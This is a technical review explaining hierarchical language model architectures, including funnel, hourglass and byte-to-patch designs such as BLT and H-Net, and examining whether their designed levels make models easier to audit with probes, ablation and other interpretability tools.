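# Language models with designed levels: how they work and whether they are easier to audit

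## What is claimed for designed levels

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Nearly all the well-known ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers at one resolution. Some designers have instead divided the network into explicit levels. In one family of models, part of the network works on individual bytes while another part works on patches, which are runs of bytes treated as one unit. Sentence-level models predict the next sentence as a single vector (a list of numbers), which a separate decoder turns into words. Two-timescale networks have two memories, one of which changes at every step and the other only every few steps.

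A designed level is a part of a network that its builders separated from the rest by sequence length, unit of prediction or update rate. A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. The coarse stream consists of the activations at the level that has the shorter sequence, works on sentences or updates more slowly. The fine stream consists of the activations at the level that has the longer sequence, works on bytes or tokens, or updates faster.

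Models with designed levels are usually built for speed and better reasoning. They are also claimed to be easier to inspect than ordinary transformers, whose internal structure forms by itself. If one part of the network handled the plan of an essay and another handled the spelling, an inspector would know where to look for each.

### How an ordinary transformer turns text into a prediction

Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually three. Most language models work on tokens rather than directly on bytes. Tokens are common chunks of text, such as "the" or "ing", that come from a fixed vocabulary, and a program cuts the text into them before the model processes it. *CosmicFish-HRM* (Lakkapragada, 2026) describes a small language model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The network looks up each token's embedding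 in a table. In this model, an embedding is a vector of 448 numbers learned in training.

The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on every position separately. In the notation of Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, the matrix $X$ has one row per token, and attention computes

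$$Q = XW_Q,\quad K = XW_K,\quad V = XW_V,$$

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{\text{causal}}\right)VW_O .$$

The $W$ matrices are learned. The product $QK^\top$ gives a score to every pair of positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, so every position receives a weighted average of the rows of $V$. The mask $M_{\text{causal}}$ puts minus infinity wherever a position would draw on a later token, which makes that weight zero.

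A whole layer, in the form that Lakkapragada uses, is

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)),\qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h')),$$

where Norm rescales the vectors and MLP is the feed-forward network. The plus signs matter a good deal for inspection. A layer adds to the vector at each position and does not replace it, so the vector is a running sum of the embedding and everything that the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever an early layer computes for the benefit of a later one has to travel in it.

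After the last layer, an output head converts the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "The cat sat on the", the token "mat" might get a probability of 0.3. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

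A model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and lower is better. The unit is the bit when the logarithm is base 2. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/16 therefore has a loss of 4 bits per token. Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Losses per token are not comparable between models that split text into tokens differently, because a model with longer tokens has to predict more text at each step. Researchers therefore divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. If tokens average four bytes, 4 bits per token is 1 bit per byte.

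This kind of transformer is flat, meaning it processes one sequence at one resolution. For example, a thousand tokens enter as a thousand vectors, and the last layer outputs a thousand vectors.

### What an auditor wants to know, and with what tools

An audit is an outsider's inspection of a model's internal computation to establish what the model computes and why it gave an output. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. The auditor may want to know whether the applicant's address affected the decision, and whether it would affect the decision for the next applicant too. The explanation the model generates when asked may not match the computation behind the rejection.

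Many models write out intermediate reasoning, which at least gives the auditor something to read, but networks that reason in their activations leave no such record. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) remark in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that the property that makes these networks appealing also removes their "most accessible audit trail". The auditor then has to analyze the activations themselves.

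The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) gave models sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They took one vector per sentence (in the language models, the vector at the final period) and trained separate probes to identify the subject, the verb and the object. A linear probe computes $Wh + b$, a weighted sum of the activations $h$ for each candidate answer. The probes were highly accurate, so the single vector encodes who sees whom, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

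A logit lens lets an auditor inspect a middle layer without a new classifier. The auditor applies the model's own output head to the residual stream at that layer, as though the network ended there, and checks which tokens score highest. For a question about the capital of France, the auditor could look for the first layer at which "Paris" scores highest.

Intermediate states can also be decoded in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the network a slowly updated memory, $z_H$, and a quickly updated one, $z_L$. To decode the two states at each step, they passed them once through the slow module and then through the output head. In mazes, the decoded pictures showed several candidate routes at first. The blocked routes then disappeared, and later steps refined what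 remained.

An auditor who does not know in advance what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. In its common form it computes features $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a reconstruction $\hat h = W_d f + b_d$. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, so that the network reproduces the vector while keeping most features at zero. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, trained such networks on HRM's states, turning 512 numbers into 2,048 features. Removing one of these features had an effect mainly along a particular pair of maze corridors.

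Ablation means removing something to see what changes. Rodrigues and Kang ablated HRM's slow state at every step on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, and the share of correctly filled cells fell by 19.3 percentage points. Activation patching replaces or disturbs activations in one run, often with those from another. Rodrigues and Kang also inserted the slow state from one Sudoku puzzle into the run for a second puzzle. The answer shifted toward the first puzzle's constraints and even overwrote some of the second puzzle's clues. Because ablation and patching change the computation, they can provide evidence about causes that a probe or a logit lens cannot.

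### The levels that form by themselves

Han describes a widely held intuition, with some support from studies of activations, that the lower layers of a flat transformer capture surface patterns, the middle layers syntax and the upper layers meaning. In "The dogs that chased the cat were tired", early layers would register that "dogs" is plural, middle layers would connect it to "were" across the intervening clause, and late layers would represent that the dogs, not the cat, are tired. Such levels would be emergent, meaning that training produces them in a network whose layers were all alike at the start.

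Even if the picture fits real models well, which is an empirical question, it gives an auditor no boundaries between levels. No builder chose the layer at which syntax stops, and the residual stream carries spelling, grammar and meaning in the same vector.

Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, makes this a general criticism of language models. Researchers recover concepts from a finished model with probes or sparse autoencoders, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that those concepts are stable, controllable or similar to human ones. A second sparse autoencoder trained on the same model from a different random start recovers only a fraction of the first one's features. Shani proposes building explicit concepts into the model, in the architecture or elsewhere in the pipeline.

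### Who has claimed what

Designers of models with levels have mostly claimed better output or greater efficiency, and have claimed less about inspection. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) present Meta's sentence-level model and list "explicit hierarchical structure" among its main characteristics. They say this structure makes long output more readable and easier for a user to edit locally. Their wider argument draws on how people work. Someone preparing a fifteen-minute talk plans a flow of ideas, and the wording can differ each time. They grant that flat models may learn a hierarchy implicitly, but hold that an explicit one is better suited to coherent long texts. *Dynamic Large Concept Models*, which presents a design whose coarse units vary in length, describes those units as "semantic concepts" and gives efficiency and benchmark accuracy as the gains.

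Papers on two-timescale networks are more specific about what each level does. Wang and colleagues assign "slow, abstract planning" to HRM's slow module and "rapid, detailed computations" to its fast module. Lakkapragada, who put a similar pair of modules inside a language model, describes states at "different abstraction levels", but says more cautiously that the slow module is "intended" to capture abstract reasoning. If these descriptions were accurate, an auditor could look for the plan in one state and the details in the other. But Wang and colleagues leave open which algorithm HRM carries out, and call the question important for interpretability. Miyanishi and Morimura call the idea that the slow state plans globally and the fast state refines locally "a hypothesis, not a mechanistic measurement".

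Rodrigues and Kang, who studied HRM but did not design it, come closest to making the full claim. They conclude that its hierarchy provides "two interpretable, intervenable, and separable recurrent modes", but add that what each mode contributes varies from task to task.

Shani makes the most general case, arguing that building concepts into the core of a model makes them "directly addressable and editable", whereas searching for them afterwards gives the weakest guarantee that the concepts found are really there. Shani also cautions that working above the level of tokens and working with human concepts are separate properties, and that no shared benchmark yet compares built-in concepts with those recovered afterwards. The case therefore rests largely on what the architecture could guarantee, and there has been little measurement so far of how it performs in practice.

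Some related work makes bolder claims about a different structure. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, report a model from their company, Guide Labs, that forces its predictions through a module of explicit concepts. They say they can explain any token it generates in terms that people understand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a module of this type between the transformer and the output head. This is a bottleneck, a set of activations that every route from input to output must cross and that can carry only limited information. It is not a hierarchy, since it needs no coarser or slower stream, but advocates of designed levels need something like it. Reading the coarse stream gives an auditor a full account of what shapes the output only if there is no bypass, meaning a route by which information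 reaches the output without crossing that stream.

The claims for designed levels also draw on an everyday expectation that layered explanations are easier to follow than flat ones. *HiBRIDGE* (2026), which concerns a robot that talks with groups of people, cites earlier work supporting this expectation and sets out to test whether users find hierarchical explanations of the robot's behaviour more understandable, coherent and useful. Hopes for tidy explanations can understandably carry over to the computation itself, although an explanation can be tidy for users without the computation being tidy.

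### The argument in six premises

The practical appeal of designed levels is clearest in sentence-level models. Barrault and colleagues assume 10 to 20 tokens per sentence, so a 3,000-token document becomes 150 to 300 vectors, and their model includes a decoder that turns each vector back into a sentence. An auditor would have far fewer items to inspect and could read each one as a sentence. Getting from this example to the general claim that designed levels make a model easier to audit takes six premises. One of them uses the idea of a level of abstraction, a way of describing content that keeps some distinctions and drops others, as a summary keeps the events of a story and drops the wording.

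1. Models with designed levels perform well enough for people to use them.
2. Their levels match abstractions that people recognise, such as words, propositions or plans.
3. Each level keeps one role across tasks.
4. What an auditor can read at a level is what drives the output.
5. Flat models, with their emergent levels, do not offer the same.
6. The coarse stream carries everything that matters, and an auditor can read it.

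## Levels made by shortening the sequence: funnel, hourglass and byte-to-patch models

One way to give a network a designed level is to shorten its sequence partway through. Given a thousand tokens, a shortening model uses a thousand vectors in its first and last layers but perhaps 250 in the layers between, each representing a stretch of the text. The 250 vectors are the coarse stream, and the thousand in the outer layers are the fine stream.

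Designers shortened the sequence mainly to save computation. The computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. The computation for the feed-forward networks grows only in proportion to the length, but it makes up nearly all of the total in large models. Yu, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *MEGABYTE*, put the feed-forward share at more than 98% of the operations in a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. A sequence a quarter as long needs a quarter of the feed-forward computation, and designers can use the computation they save for more or larger layers.

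Shortening the sequence creates two difficulties. The network must make a prediction at every position of the original text, so it has to restore the full length before the output. In a model that generates text, predictions also must not use later tokens, and this rule is easy to break when one vector stands for several tokens.

### Funnel-Transformer and Hourglass

Dai, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Funnel-Transformer*, started from tasks that need only one vector for the whole text, such as sorting reviews by sentiment. Their encoder has several blocks of transformer layers. Between blocks, it averages each pair of neighbouring vectors (mean pooling), so 512 vectors become 256 and then 128.

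A plain average is a crude summary. The first attention step after each pooling therefore takes its queries from the short sequence $h'$ and its keys and values from the long sequence $h$:

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h' + \mathrm{Attn}(Q = h',\; KV = h)\big).$$

Each vector in the shortened sequence starts as the average of two neighbours, to which the model adds a weighted mixture of vectors from the whole unshortened sequence. Three blocks of six layers use at most as much computation as $6 + 6/2 + 6/4 = 10.5$ full-length layers, so an 18-layer funnel needs less computation than a flat 12-layer model of the same width.

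In pretraining, the model has to recover tokens that the trainers have hidden, about 15% of the text, and for this every token needs its own vector. A small decoder restores the length by repeating each coarse vector, four times in the three-block model. Nothing then distinguishes a position from its three neighbours. Dai and colleagues solve this by adding the output of the first block, which still has its full length, to the repeated vectors:

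$$g = h^{1} + h^{\text{up}}.$$

This sum is a skip connection, which carries activations from an early part of the network to a late one, bypassing the layers in between. Two more transformer layers then combine the detail in $h^1$ with the coarse information in $h^{\text{up}}$. For classification, Dai and colleagues discard the decoder after pretraining and keep only the funnel.

Funnel-Transformer fills in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so it can use later tokens freely. In *Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models*, Nawrot, Tworkowski and colleagues (2021) applied the same shape to left-to-right generation in a model called Hourglass. If Hourglass pooled three tokens into one vector and used that vector to help predict the same three tokens, it would predict the first token from a vector that already contained it. Training would reward copying, and the trained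 model would be useless for generation, when the token does not exist yet.

Transformers already shift their input one place to the right, so that the position where the model predicts a token holds only the token before it. Hourglass shifts it by a further $k-1$ places just before pooling groups of $k$. For nine tokens and $k=3$, the groups and the predictions that they serve are

$$(0,0,0)\to x_1,x_2,x_3 \qquad (x_1,x_2,x_3)\to x_4,x_5,x_6 \qquad (x_4,x_5,x_6)\to x_7,x_8,x_9 .$$

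If the shift were one place shorter, the first group would be $(0,0,x_1)$ and the model would use $x_1$ to predict $x_1$. An extra shift of $k-1$ is the smallest that prevents this.

Because of the shift, the coarse stream contains nothing later than $x_3$ when the model predicts $x_6$, so any information about $x_4$ and $x_5$ has to arrive through layers that work at full length. Nawrot and colleagues illustrate this with strings such as A#AC#CD#D, in which each random letter returns after a "#". A flat transformer can predict two symbols out of three, because it only has to copy the returning letter from two places back. An Hourglass model with $k=3$ and no full-length layers can only guess the returning letter, because at that point it has just a coarse vector from before the current group and the embedding of the preceding symbol, "#". A single full-length layer removes the problem. Full-length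 layers also reduced the loss on a Wikipedia benchmark, from 1.460 bits per character with none to 1.171 with one before the shortening and one after the restoration.

Hourglass can restore the length by repeating each coarse vector or by using attention. In the attention version, each full-length position computes a query from the vector it had before shortening, usually with a projected coarse vector added, and uses that query to attend to the coarse sequence. The middle of an Hourglass can contain another Hourglass, which shortens the sequence again.

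### From fixed groups to variable patches

Groups of three tokens end after every third token, regardless of the text. *Efficient Transformers with Dynamic Token Pooling* (Nawrot, Chorowski and colleagues, 2022) lets the groups vary in length. A small classifier predicts from each character's vector whether a group ends there. The model then averages the vectors in each group, processes the averages and copies the results back to the characters.

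MegaByte, the model of Yu and colleagues, keeps fixed groups but works directly on bytes. It joins the embeddings of, say, eight bytes into one patch vector, runs a large global transformer over the patches, and uses a small local transformer to generate the next patch one byte at a time. It generates bytes one at a time because the bytes in a patch depend on each other. If "cat" and "dog" were equally likely, a model that predicted the three letters independently would also give probability to "cag" and "dot".

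*SpaceByte* (Slagle, 2024) sets the boundaries with a fixed rule instead of a classifier. The first letter of a word is usually the hardest to predict, so the large layers run after a space, a punctuation mark or a similar byte, unless another such byte comes directly before it.

### The Byte Latent Transformer

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, replaced the rule about spaces with a direct estimate of how hard the next byte is to predict. Their model from Meta, usually called BLT, has a large global transformer between two small byte-level ones, a local encoder and a local decoder. A separate small language model, typically with 100 million parameters, determines where the patches begin.

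For every position $i$, this small model computes a probability for each possible byte $v$ from the preceding bytes $x_{<i}$. The entropy of these probabilities is

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i}).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 bits when one byte is certain and 8 bits when all 256 bytes are equally likely. If the next byte is certainly a digit but could equally well be any of the ten, the entropy is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. A new patch begins at byte $i$ whenever

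$$H(x_i) > \theta_g ,$$

where $\theta_g$ is a threshold. Pagnoni and colleagues also tried a second rule, which begins a patch where the entropy jumps: $H(x_i) - H(x_{i-1}) > \theta_r$. *When the next byte's type is fixed*, a paper on the weaknesses of this kind of patching, (2026) traces the use of entropy spikes as boundaries to the dynamic pooling work, where they were one of several ways of training the classifier.

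The threshold controls how much compute the model uses. Pagnoni and colleagues choose it to give a particular average patch size on the training data, such as 4.5, 6 or 8 bytes. According to *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (2026), the default layout of Meta's one-billion-parameter BLT starts a patch at about 26% of bytes, and a threshold of about 3.32 bits lowers this to 10%. The threshold can also be changed after training.

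Both rules use only earlier bytes, which matters for generation. Ordinary tokenizers lack this property because later text can change how they split earlier text. The entropy rule has a weakness with repetitive text, where the small model's entropies fall as it processes more repetitions and the patches grow longer. For their largest training run, Pagnoni and colleagues used the jump rule and cleared the small model's context at every new line.

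#### A worked example

The phrase "Paris is in France" has 18 bytes, including three spaces. The entropies below are invented, and the threshold is 2 bits. An underscore stands for a space.

| Patch | Entropy before each of its bytes, in bits |
|---|---|
| `P` | 4.5 |
| `aris_` | 2.4, 1.6, 0.7, 0.1, 0.4 |
| `is_` | 2.9, 1.0, 0.2 |
| `in_` | 3.5, 0.9, 0.6 |
| `France` | 2.6, 0.7, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |

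Five bytes exceed the threshold, so there are five patches, and the global model runs once per patch. A flat byte-level transformer would run all its layers at all 18 positions. With a threshold of 3.32 bits, only the "P" and the "i" of "in" would begin patches, and the global model would run twice. The jump rule with $\theta_r = 1.5$ would give four patches, because the entropy falls from "P" to "a" and so "Paris" is not split.

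A rough calculation shows the saving. Yu and colleagues count about two operations per parameter for each position a transformer processes. Suppose the global model has 1 billion parameters and the two local models have 0.1 billion between them. The phrase then takes $2 \times (5 \times 1 + 18 \times 0.1) = 13.6$ billion operations. A flat byte-level model with 1.1 billion parameters would need $2 \times 18 \times 1.1 = 39.6$ billion. These figures leave out the comparisons between positions in attention and the small entropy model, which must run at every byte.

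#### From bytes to patches and back

The local encoder first looks up a vector for each byte in a table with 256 rows. A single byte gives little information about its context, so the encoder adds vectors for the strings of three to eight bytes that end at that position. There are too many such strings to give each its own row, so a hash function, which turns any string into a number, assigns each one to a row in a table of fixed size. Some strings therefore share a row.

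The byte vectors then pass through one or a few transformer layers, in which each byte can attend to a window of preceding bytes (512 in these models). After each layer, the encoder combines the byte vectors into patch vectors by cross-attention, in which each patch supplies a query and only the bytes inside that patch supply the keys and values. The encoder initially forms each query by pooling the vectors of the patch's bytes. In the example, the vector for `in_` draws on three byte positions, but the encoder's layers have already mixed information from earlier bytes into those positions.

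The global model is an ordinary causal transformer over patches. It turns the patch vectors $p_1, p_2, \dots$ into output vectors $o_1, o_2, \dots$, each of which can depend on the current patch and all earlier ones. The global model does most of the computation. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes BLT and a later model, Bolmo, as having one byte-level layer at the start, 16 to 32 layers on the short sequence, and 4 to 9 byte-level layers at the end.

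In the local decoder the bytes supply the queries and the patch outputs supply the keys and values. If $D_l$ stands for the byte vectors after decoder layer $l$, the computation is

$$D_0 = h_{\text{last}}, \qquad B_l = D_{l-1} + W_o\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad D_l = \mathrm{Layer}_l(B_l).$$

The queries $Q$ come from $D_{l-1}$, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the patch outputs. The symbol $h_{\text{last}}$ stands for the byte vectors from the encoder's last layer. The final byte vectors give the probabilities for the next byte.

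A byte inside an unfinished patch can't use that patch's output, because that output would reveal later bytes. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) states the rule that each byte draws on the output for the previous patch, except the last byte of a patch, which draws on the output for its own. Suppose the model has generated "Paris is in" and a space. The small model puts the entropy of the next byte at 2.6 bits, above the threshold, so the patch `in_` is complete. The encoder forms its vector, the global model runs, and the decoder uses the new output to predict "F". After "F" the entropy is only 0.7 bits, so no new patch begins. The decoder predicts "r" from the same global output and the byte vectors, which now include one for "F". It produces "ance" in the same way, without running the global model again.

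*Scratchpad Patching* (Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues, 2026) calls this delay patch lag, and it increases with patch size. To reduce it, the paper's method runs the global model on the unfinished patch at bytes where the entropy is high. Later bytes in the patch can use the result, but the model then discards it, and later patches use only the finished patch's vector.

### H-Net

BLT needs a separate model to place its boundaries, and training the main model does not improve them. H-Net, introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025), learns where to place boundaries as part of its own training. An encoder processes the bytes, a larger main network processes a shorter sequence of chunks, and a decoder returns to bytes. The encoder and decoder consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers, which update a running state at every byte instead of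 comparing positions in pairs.

#### The boundary score

A component called the router compares each byte's encoder output $\hat x_t$ with that of the preceding byte. It multiplies the two vectors by separate learned matrices, $W_q$ and $W_k$, and computes

$$p_t = \frac{1 - \cos\big(W_q \hat x_t,\; W_k \hat x_{t-1}\big)}{2}.$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two resulting vectors. If they point the same way, $\cos$ is 1 and the score $p_t$ is 0. If they are at right angles, $\cos$ is 0 and $p_t$ is 0.5. If they point in opposite directions, $\cos$ is $-1$ and $p_t$ is 1. The model places a boundary wherever $p_t \ge 0.5$, and always at the first byte. The idea is that a change of context makes neighbouring vectors less alike.

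The model shortens the sequence by keeping the vectors at the boundaries and dropping the others. The encoder's running state has already carried information from earlier bytes into each remaining vector, which limits the loss. Keeping the boundary vectors also lets the main network run as soon as it receives a boundary byte, whereas BLT's waits for the chunk to end. If the boundary were at the space before "France", a new output would be available for predicting "F", but if it were at "F", the output would first help predict "r".

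#### How gradients reach the boundaries

Training adjusts a network by following gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. With a yes-or-no boundary, moving $p_t$ from 0.70 to 0.71 changes neither the boundary nor the loss, so training gets no signal about whether the boundary helped. The dynamic pooling model could avoid this problem by adding random noise to its boundary probabilities, but Hwang and colleagues say that earlier methods of learning boundaries jointly with the model were too unstable to scale beyond small models.

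H-Net makes the output of the main network depend smoothly on the scores. If $\hat z_t$ is the main network's output for chunk $t$ and $P_t$ the score of the boundary that opened it, the smoothed output is

$$\bar z_t = \bar z_{t-1} + P_t\,\big(\hat z_t - \bar z_{t-1}\big).$$

When a boundary's score is 1, the new output passes through unchanged. When the score is 0.6, the result is 60% new output and 40% smoothed output from the previous chunk, so an uncertain boundary disturbs the prediction less than a confident one. More importantly, a small change in $P_t$ now changes the prediction, so gradient descent can raise the scores of useful boundaries and lower the scores of harmful ones.

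The model then repeats each smoothed vector until the next boundary, which restores the full length. At every byte it multiplies the vector by a confidence $c_t$, equal to $p_t$ at a boundary and $1-p_t$ elsewhere. It uses a standard trick here, the straight-through estimator:

$$\mathrm{STE}(c_t) = c_t + \mathrm{stopgradient}(1 - c_t).$$

The two terms always add up to 1, so multiplying by their sum doesn't change the output. But the second term counts as a constant in backpropagation, so the factor has the same gradient as $c_t$. This also gives a training signal to scores at positions without a boundary, which the smoothing formula leaves out.

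#### The compression rate and stacked levels

Left to the prediction loss alone, the router might keep nearly every byte, which saves nothing, or so few that the main network has little to work with. Hwang and colleagues add a second loss. If $F$ is the fraction of positions that are boundaries, $G$ the average score and $N$ the desired number of bytes per chunk, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\Big((N-1)\,F\,G + (1-F)(1-G)\Big).$$

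$F$ changes in jumps and supplies no gradient, so the adjustment works through $G$. The derivative with respect to $G$ is $N(NF-1)/(N-1)$. It is positive when more than one byte in $N$ is a boundary, so training lowers the scores, and negative when fewer are, so training raises them. For $N=6$, the loss is 6 if every byte is a boundary with a score of 1, and 1 if both $F$ and $G$ equal one sixth.

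The total loss is the prediction loss plus 0.03 times this term. Because the weight is so small, the term pushes compression toward the target but doesn't force it to match. Models trained with a target of six bytes per chunk ended up with 4.7 or 4.8.

The main network can itself be a complete H-Net. In a model with two stages, the outer encoder turns bytes into chunks, an inner encoder with its own router turns those chunks into larger ones, and a transformer processes the larger chunks. The inner decoder and then the outer decoder restore the original length. Each stage adds its own ratio loss. A target ratio of three at both stages would give an average of nine bytes per innermost chunk, but the trained models averaged about seven.

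During generation, the encoder and router process each new byte. The main network runs only if the router finds a boundary. The decoder runs at every byte, using the last smoothed output when there is no new boundary.

### Connections that go past the coarse stream

All of these designs pass some token-level or byte-level information to the output without sending it through the coarse stream. Zheng and colleagues write the common arrangement as a sum. If $x_n$ is the encoder's output at byte $n$ and $\tilde z$ the most recent global output that the byte may use, the decoder receives

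$$u_n = \tilde z + x_n .$$

The designs differ in what takes the place of $x_n$ and where it joins the coarse information.

| Design | Activations that go past the coarse stream | Where they join it again |
|---|---|---|
| Funnel-Transformer | Token vectors from the end of the first block | In a sum with the repeated coarse vectors, before the two decoder layers |
| Hourglass | Token vectors from just before the shortening | In a sum with the restored sequence; in the attention version they also help form the queries |
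| Dynamic pooling | Character vectors from the first group of layers | In a sum with the copied segment vectors |
| MegaByte | The embedding of the preceding byte | In a sum with the projected global output, at the input of the local model |
| SpaceByte | The whole byte-level residual stream | In the middle of the network, where the global output joins it at boundary bytes only |
| BLT | Byte vectors from the last encoder layer | At the start of the decoder, before each layer adds information from the patches |
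| H-Net | Encoder outputs after a learned linear map, separately at each stage | In a sum with the smoothed and repeated output of the next stage |

When a Funnel-Transformer is used as a classifier, its decoder is removed, along with the connection in the first row. In its basic form, MegaByte's connection carries less information than the others because an embedding identifies one byte and contains nothing from its context. Yu and colleagues also tested an extension in which the local model directly uses some positions of the previous patch.

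In SpaceByte, the coarse stream branches off from the byte stream. Slagle's code copies the byte vectors at the boundaries, pads them with zeros to the larger width of the global layers, and adds part of their output back at the same positions. The other byte vectors continue unchanged and receive information from the global layers only through attention in the later byte-level layers. Edman and Fraser use the same arrangement in models that alternate byte-level and word-level layers.

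Descriptions of BLT differ slightly on which vectors the decoder starts from. In the 2024 paper, the decoder starts from the encoder's processed byte vectors, as in the table. Kallini and colleagues describe the starting vectors as embeddings looked up for each byte. In that case, the bytes' identities would bypass the global model, but the encoder's computations on them would not. The main network receives only the boundary positions from the small entropy model.

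H-Net sends the boundary scores past the main network along with the encoder outputs, because the smoothing and the repetition both depend on those scores. Hwang and colleagues start the learned map for the encoder outputs close to zero, so the connection carries almost nothing at the start of training. They also rescale the output of every component, because the output of the many-layered main network would otherwise grow large enough to overwhelm the detail from the encoder.

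Once byte-level information has joined the decoder, it can also move between positions there, over a distance that depends on the model. MegaByte's local model works inside a single patch unless it has the extension. SpaceByte's byte-level layers use a window whose length in bytes equals the width of their vectors (512 or 768 in the main experiments), and BLT's use a 512-byte window. A stack of such layers can pass information further than a single window. The Mamba-2 layers in H-Net have no window, and their running state can carry information from any earlier byte.

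## What patch models gain and lose

The first premise is that models with designed levels perform well enough for people to use them. For byte-to-patch models, the obvious comparison is with flat transformers that work on ordinary tokens, which researchers call subword models because many tokens are pieces of words. The fairest test is at matched compute, where both models use the same number of training operations. Comparisons at matched size favour models that process longer sequences, since these do more computation with the same number of parameters.

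### Results at matched compute

Pagnoni and colleagues trained BLT and subword models at four sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The subword models used Llama 3's tokenizer, and each BLT had a global transformer the same size and shape as the subword model it was compared with. For the same training compute, BLT's bits per byte were as low as the subword models' or lower. An approximation of SpaceByte, which splits text at spaces, did better than MegaByte but stayed well behind the subword models.

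The team then trained three 8-billion-parameter models on a larger dataset with equal compute and tested them on seven benchmarks. BLT averaged 61.1%, the subword model 60.0%, and a BLT with patches based on spaces 58.0%. BLT's lead over the subword model is small, and the two are better described as roughly equal. More than half of BLT's net advantage came from HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, where it scored 35.4% against the subword model's 31.1%. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, BLT was slightly behind. Pagnoni and colleagues had also lowered BLT's entropy threshold for the tests, which improved its scores but made the global model run more often.

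The case for patch models is stronger with larger patches, because the compute they save can go into a bigger global model. With patches of eight bytes, a 6.6-billion-parameter BLT takes as much compute to run as a 3.9-billion-parameter subword model. The subword model is better after a short training run, but BLT overtakes it after about a trillion bytes of training data. That is 2.5 times the amount that makes the best use of training compute for a model of this size, and developers often train for much longer than that.

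*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that H-Net also performs about as well as subword models with equal training compute. On that paper's benchmarks, the released H-Nets with about a billion parameters averaged 52.5% with one stage and 53.2% with two, while the subword model OLMo 2 1B averaged 58.3%. The developers trained these models on different data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. Zheng and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by building H-Net's boundary method into their own two-billion-parameter model and training every variant on the same 400 billion bytes. The H-Net variant averaged 55.4% on eight language benchmarks, against 55.9% for a subword model and 54.1% for a flat byte model. On the programming benchmark MBPP, it scored 27.6%, against 23.3% for the subword model.

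### Bolmo: converting a finished subword model

Training a patch model from scratch means repeating the work that went into the best subword models. Minixhofer and colleagues avoided this by converting Olmo 3, an open subword model with 7 billion parameters. They kept its transformer as the global model and added a byte-level encoder and decoder.

The first stage of training used 9.8 billion tokens and kept the global model fixed while the new parts learned to imitate the original model. The second stage trained the whole network on 39.3 billion tokens. Together, the two stages used less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. The encoder learned to reproduce Olmo's token boundaries. When processing a prompt, it could use the byte after a possible boundary to decide whether to place one there. It matched more than 99% of Olmo's boundary decisions, so Bolmo's patches are almost the same as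 Olmo's tokens.

| Benchmarks, average score in % | Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B | BLT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character tasks | 75.1 | 56.0 | 49.3 |
| Programming | 40.7 | 39.5 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | 55.3 | 15.7 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 65.5 | 66.3 | 49.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 75.8 | 77.7 | 56.6 |
| Questions with free answers | 70.9 | 72.4 | 68.4 |

Bolmo scores close to Olmo 3 except in mathematics. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the continued training, not to the change to bytes. In programming, Bolmo solves more problems than Olmo 3 when each is allowed sixteen attempts, but with one attempt on HumanEval it solves 40.6% against Olmo 3's 49.0%.

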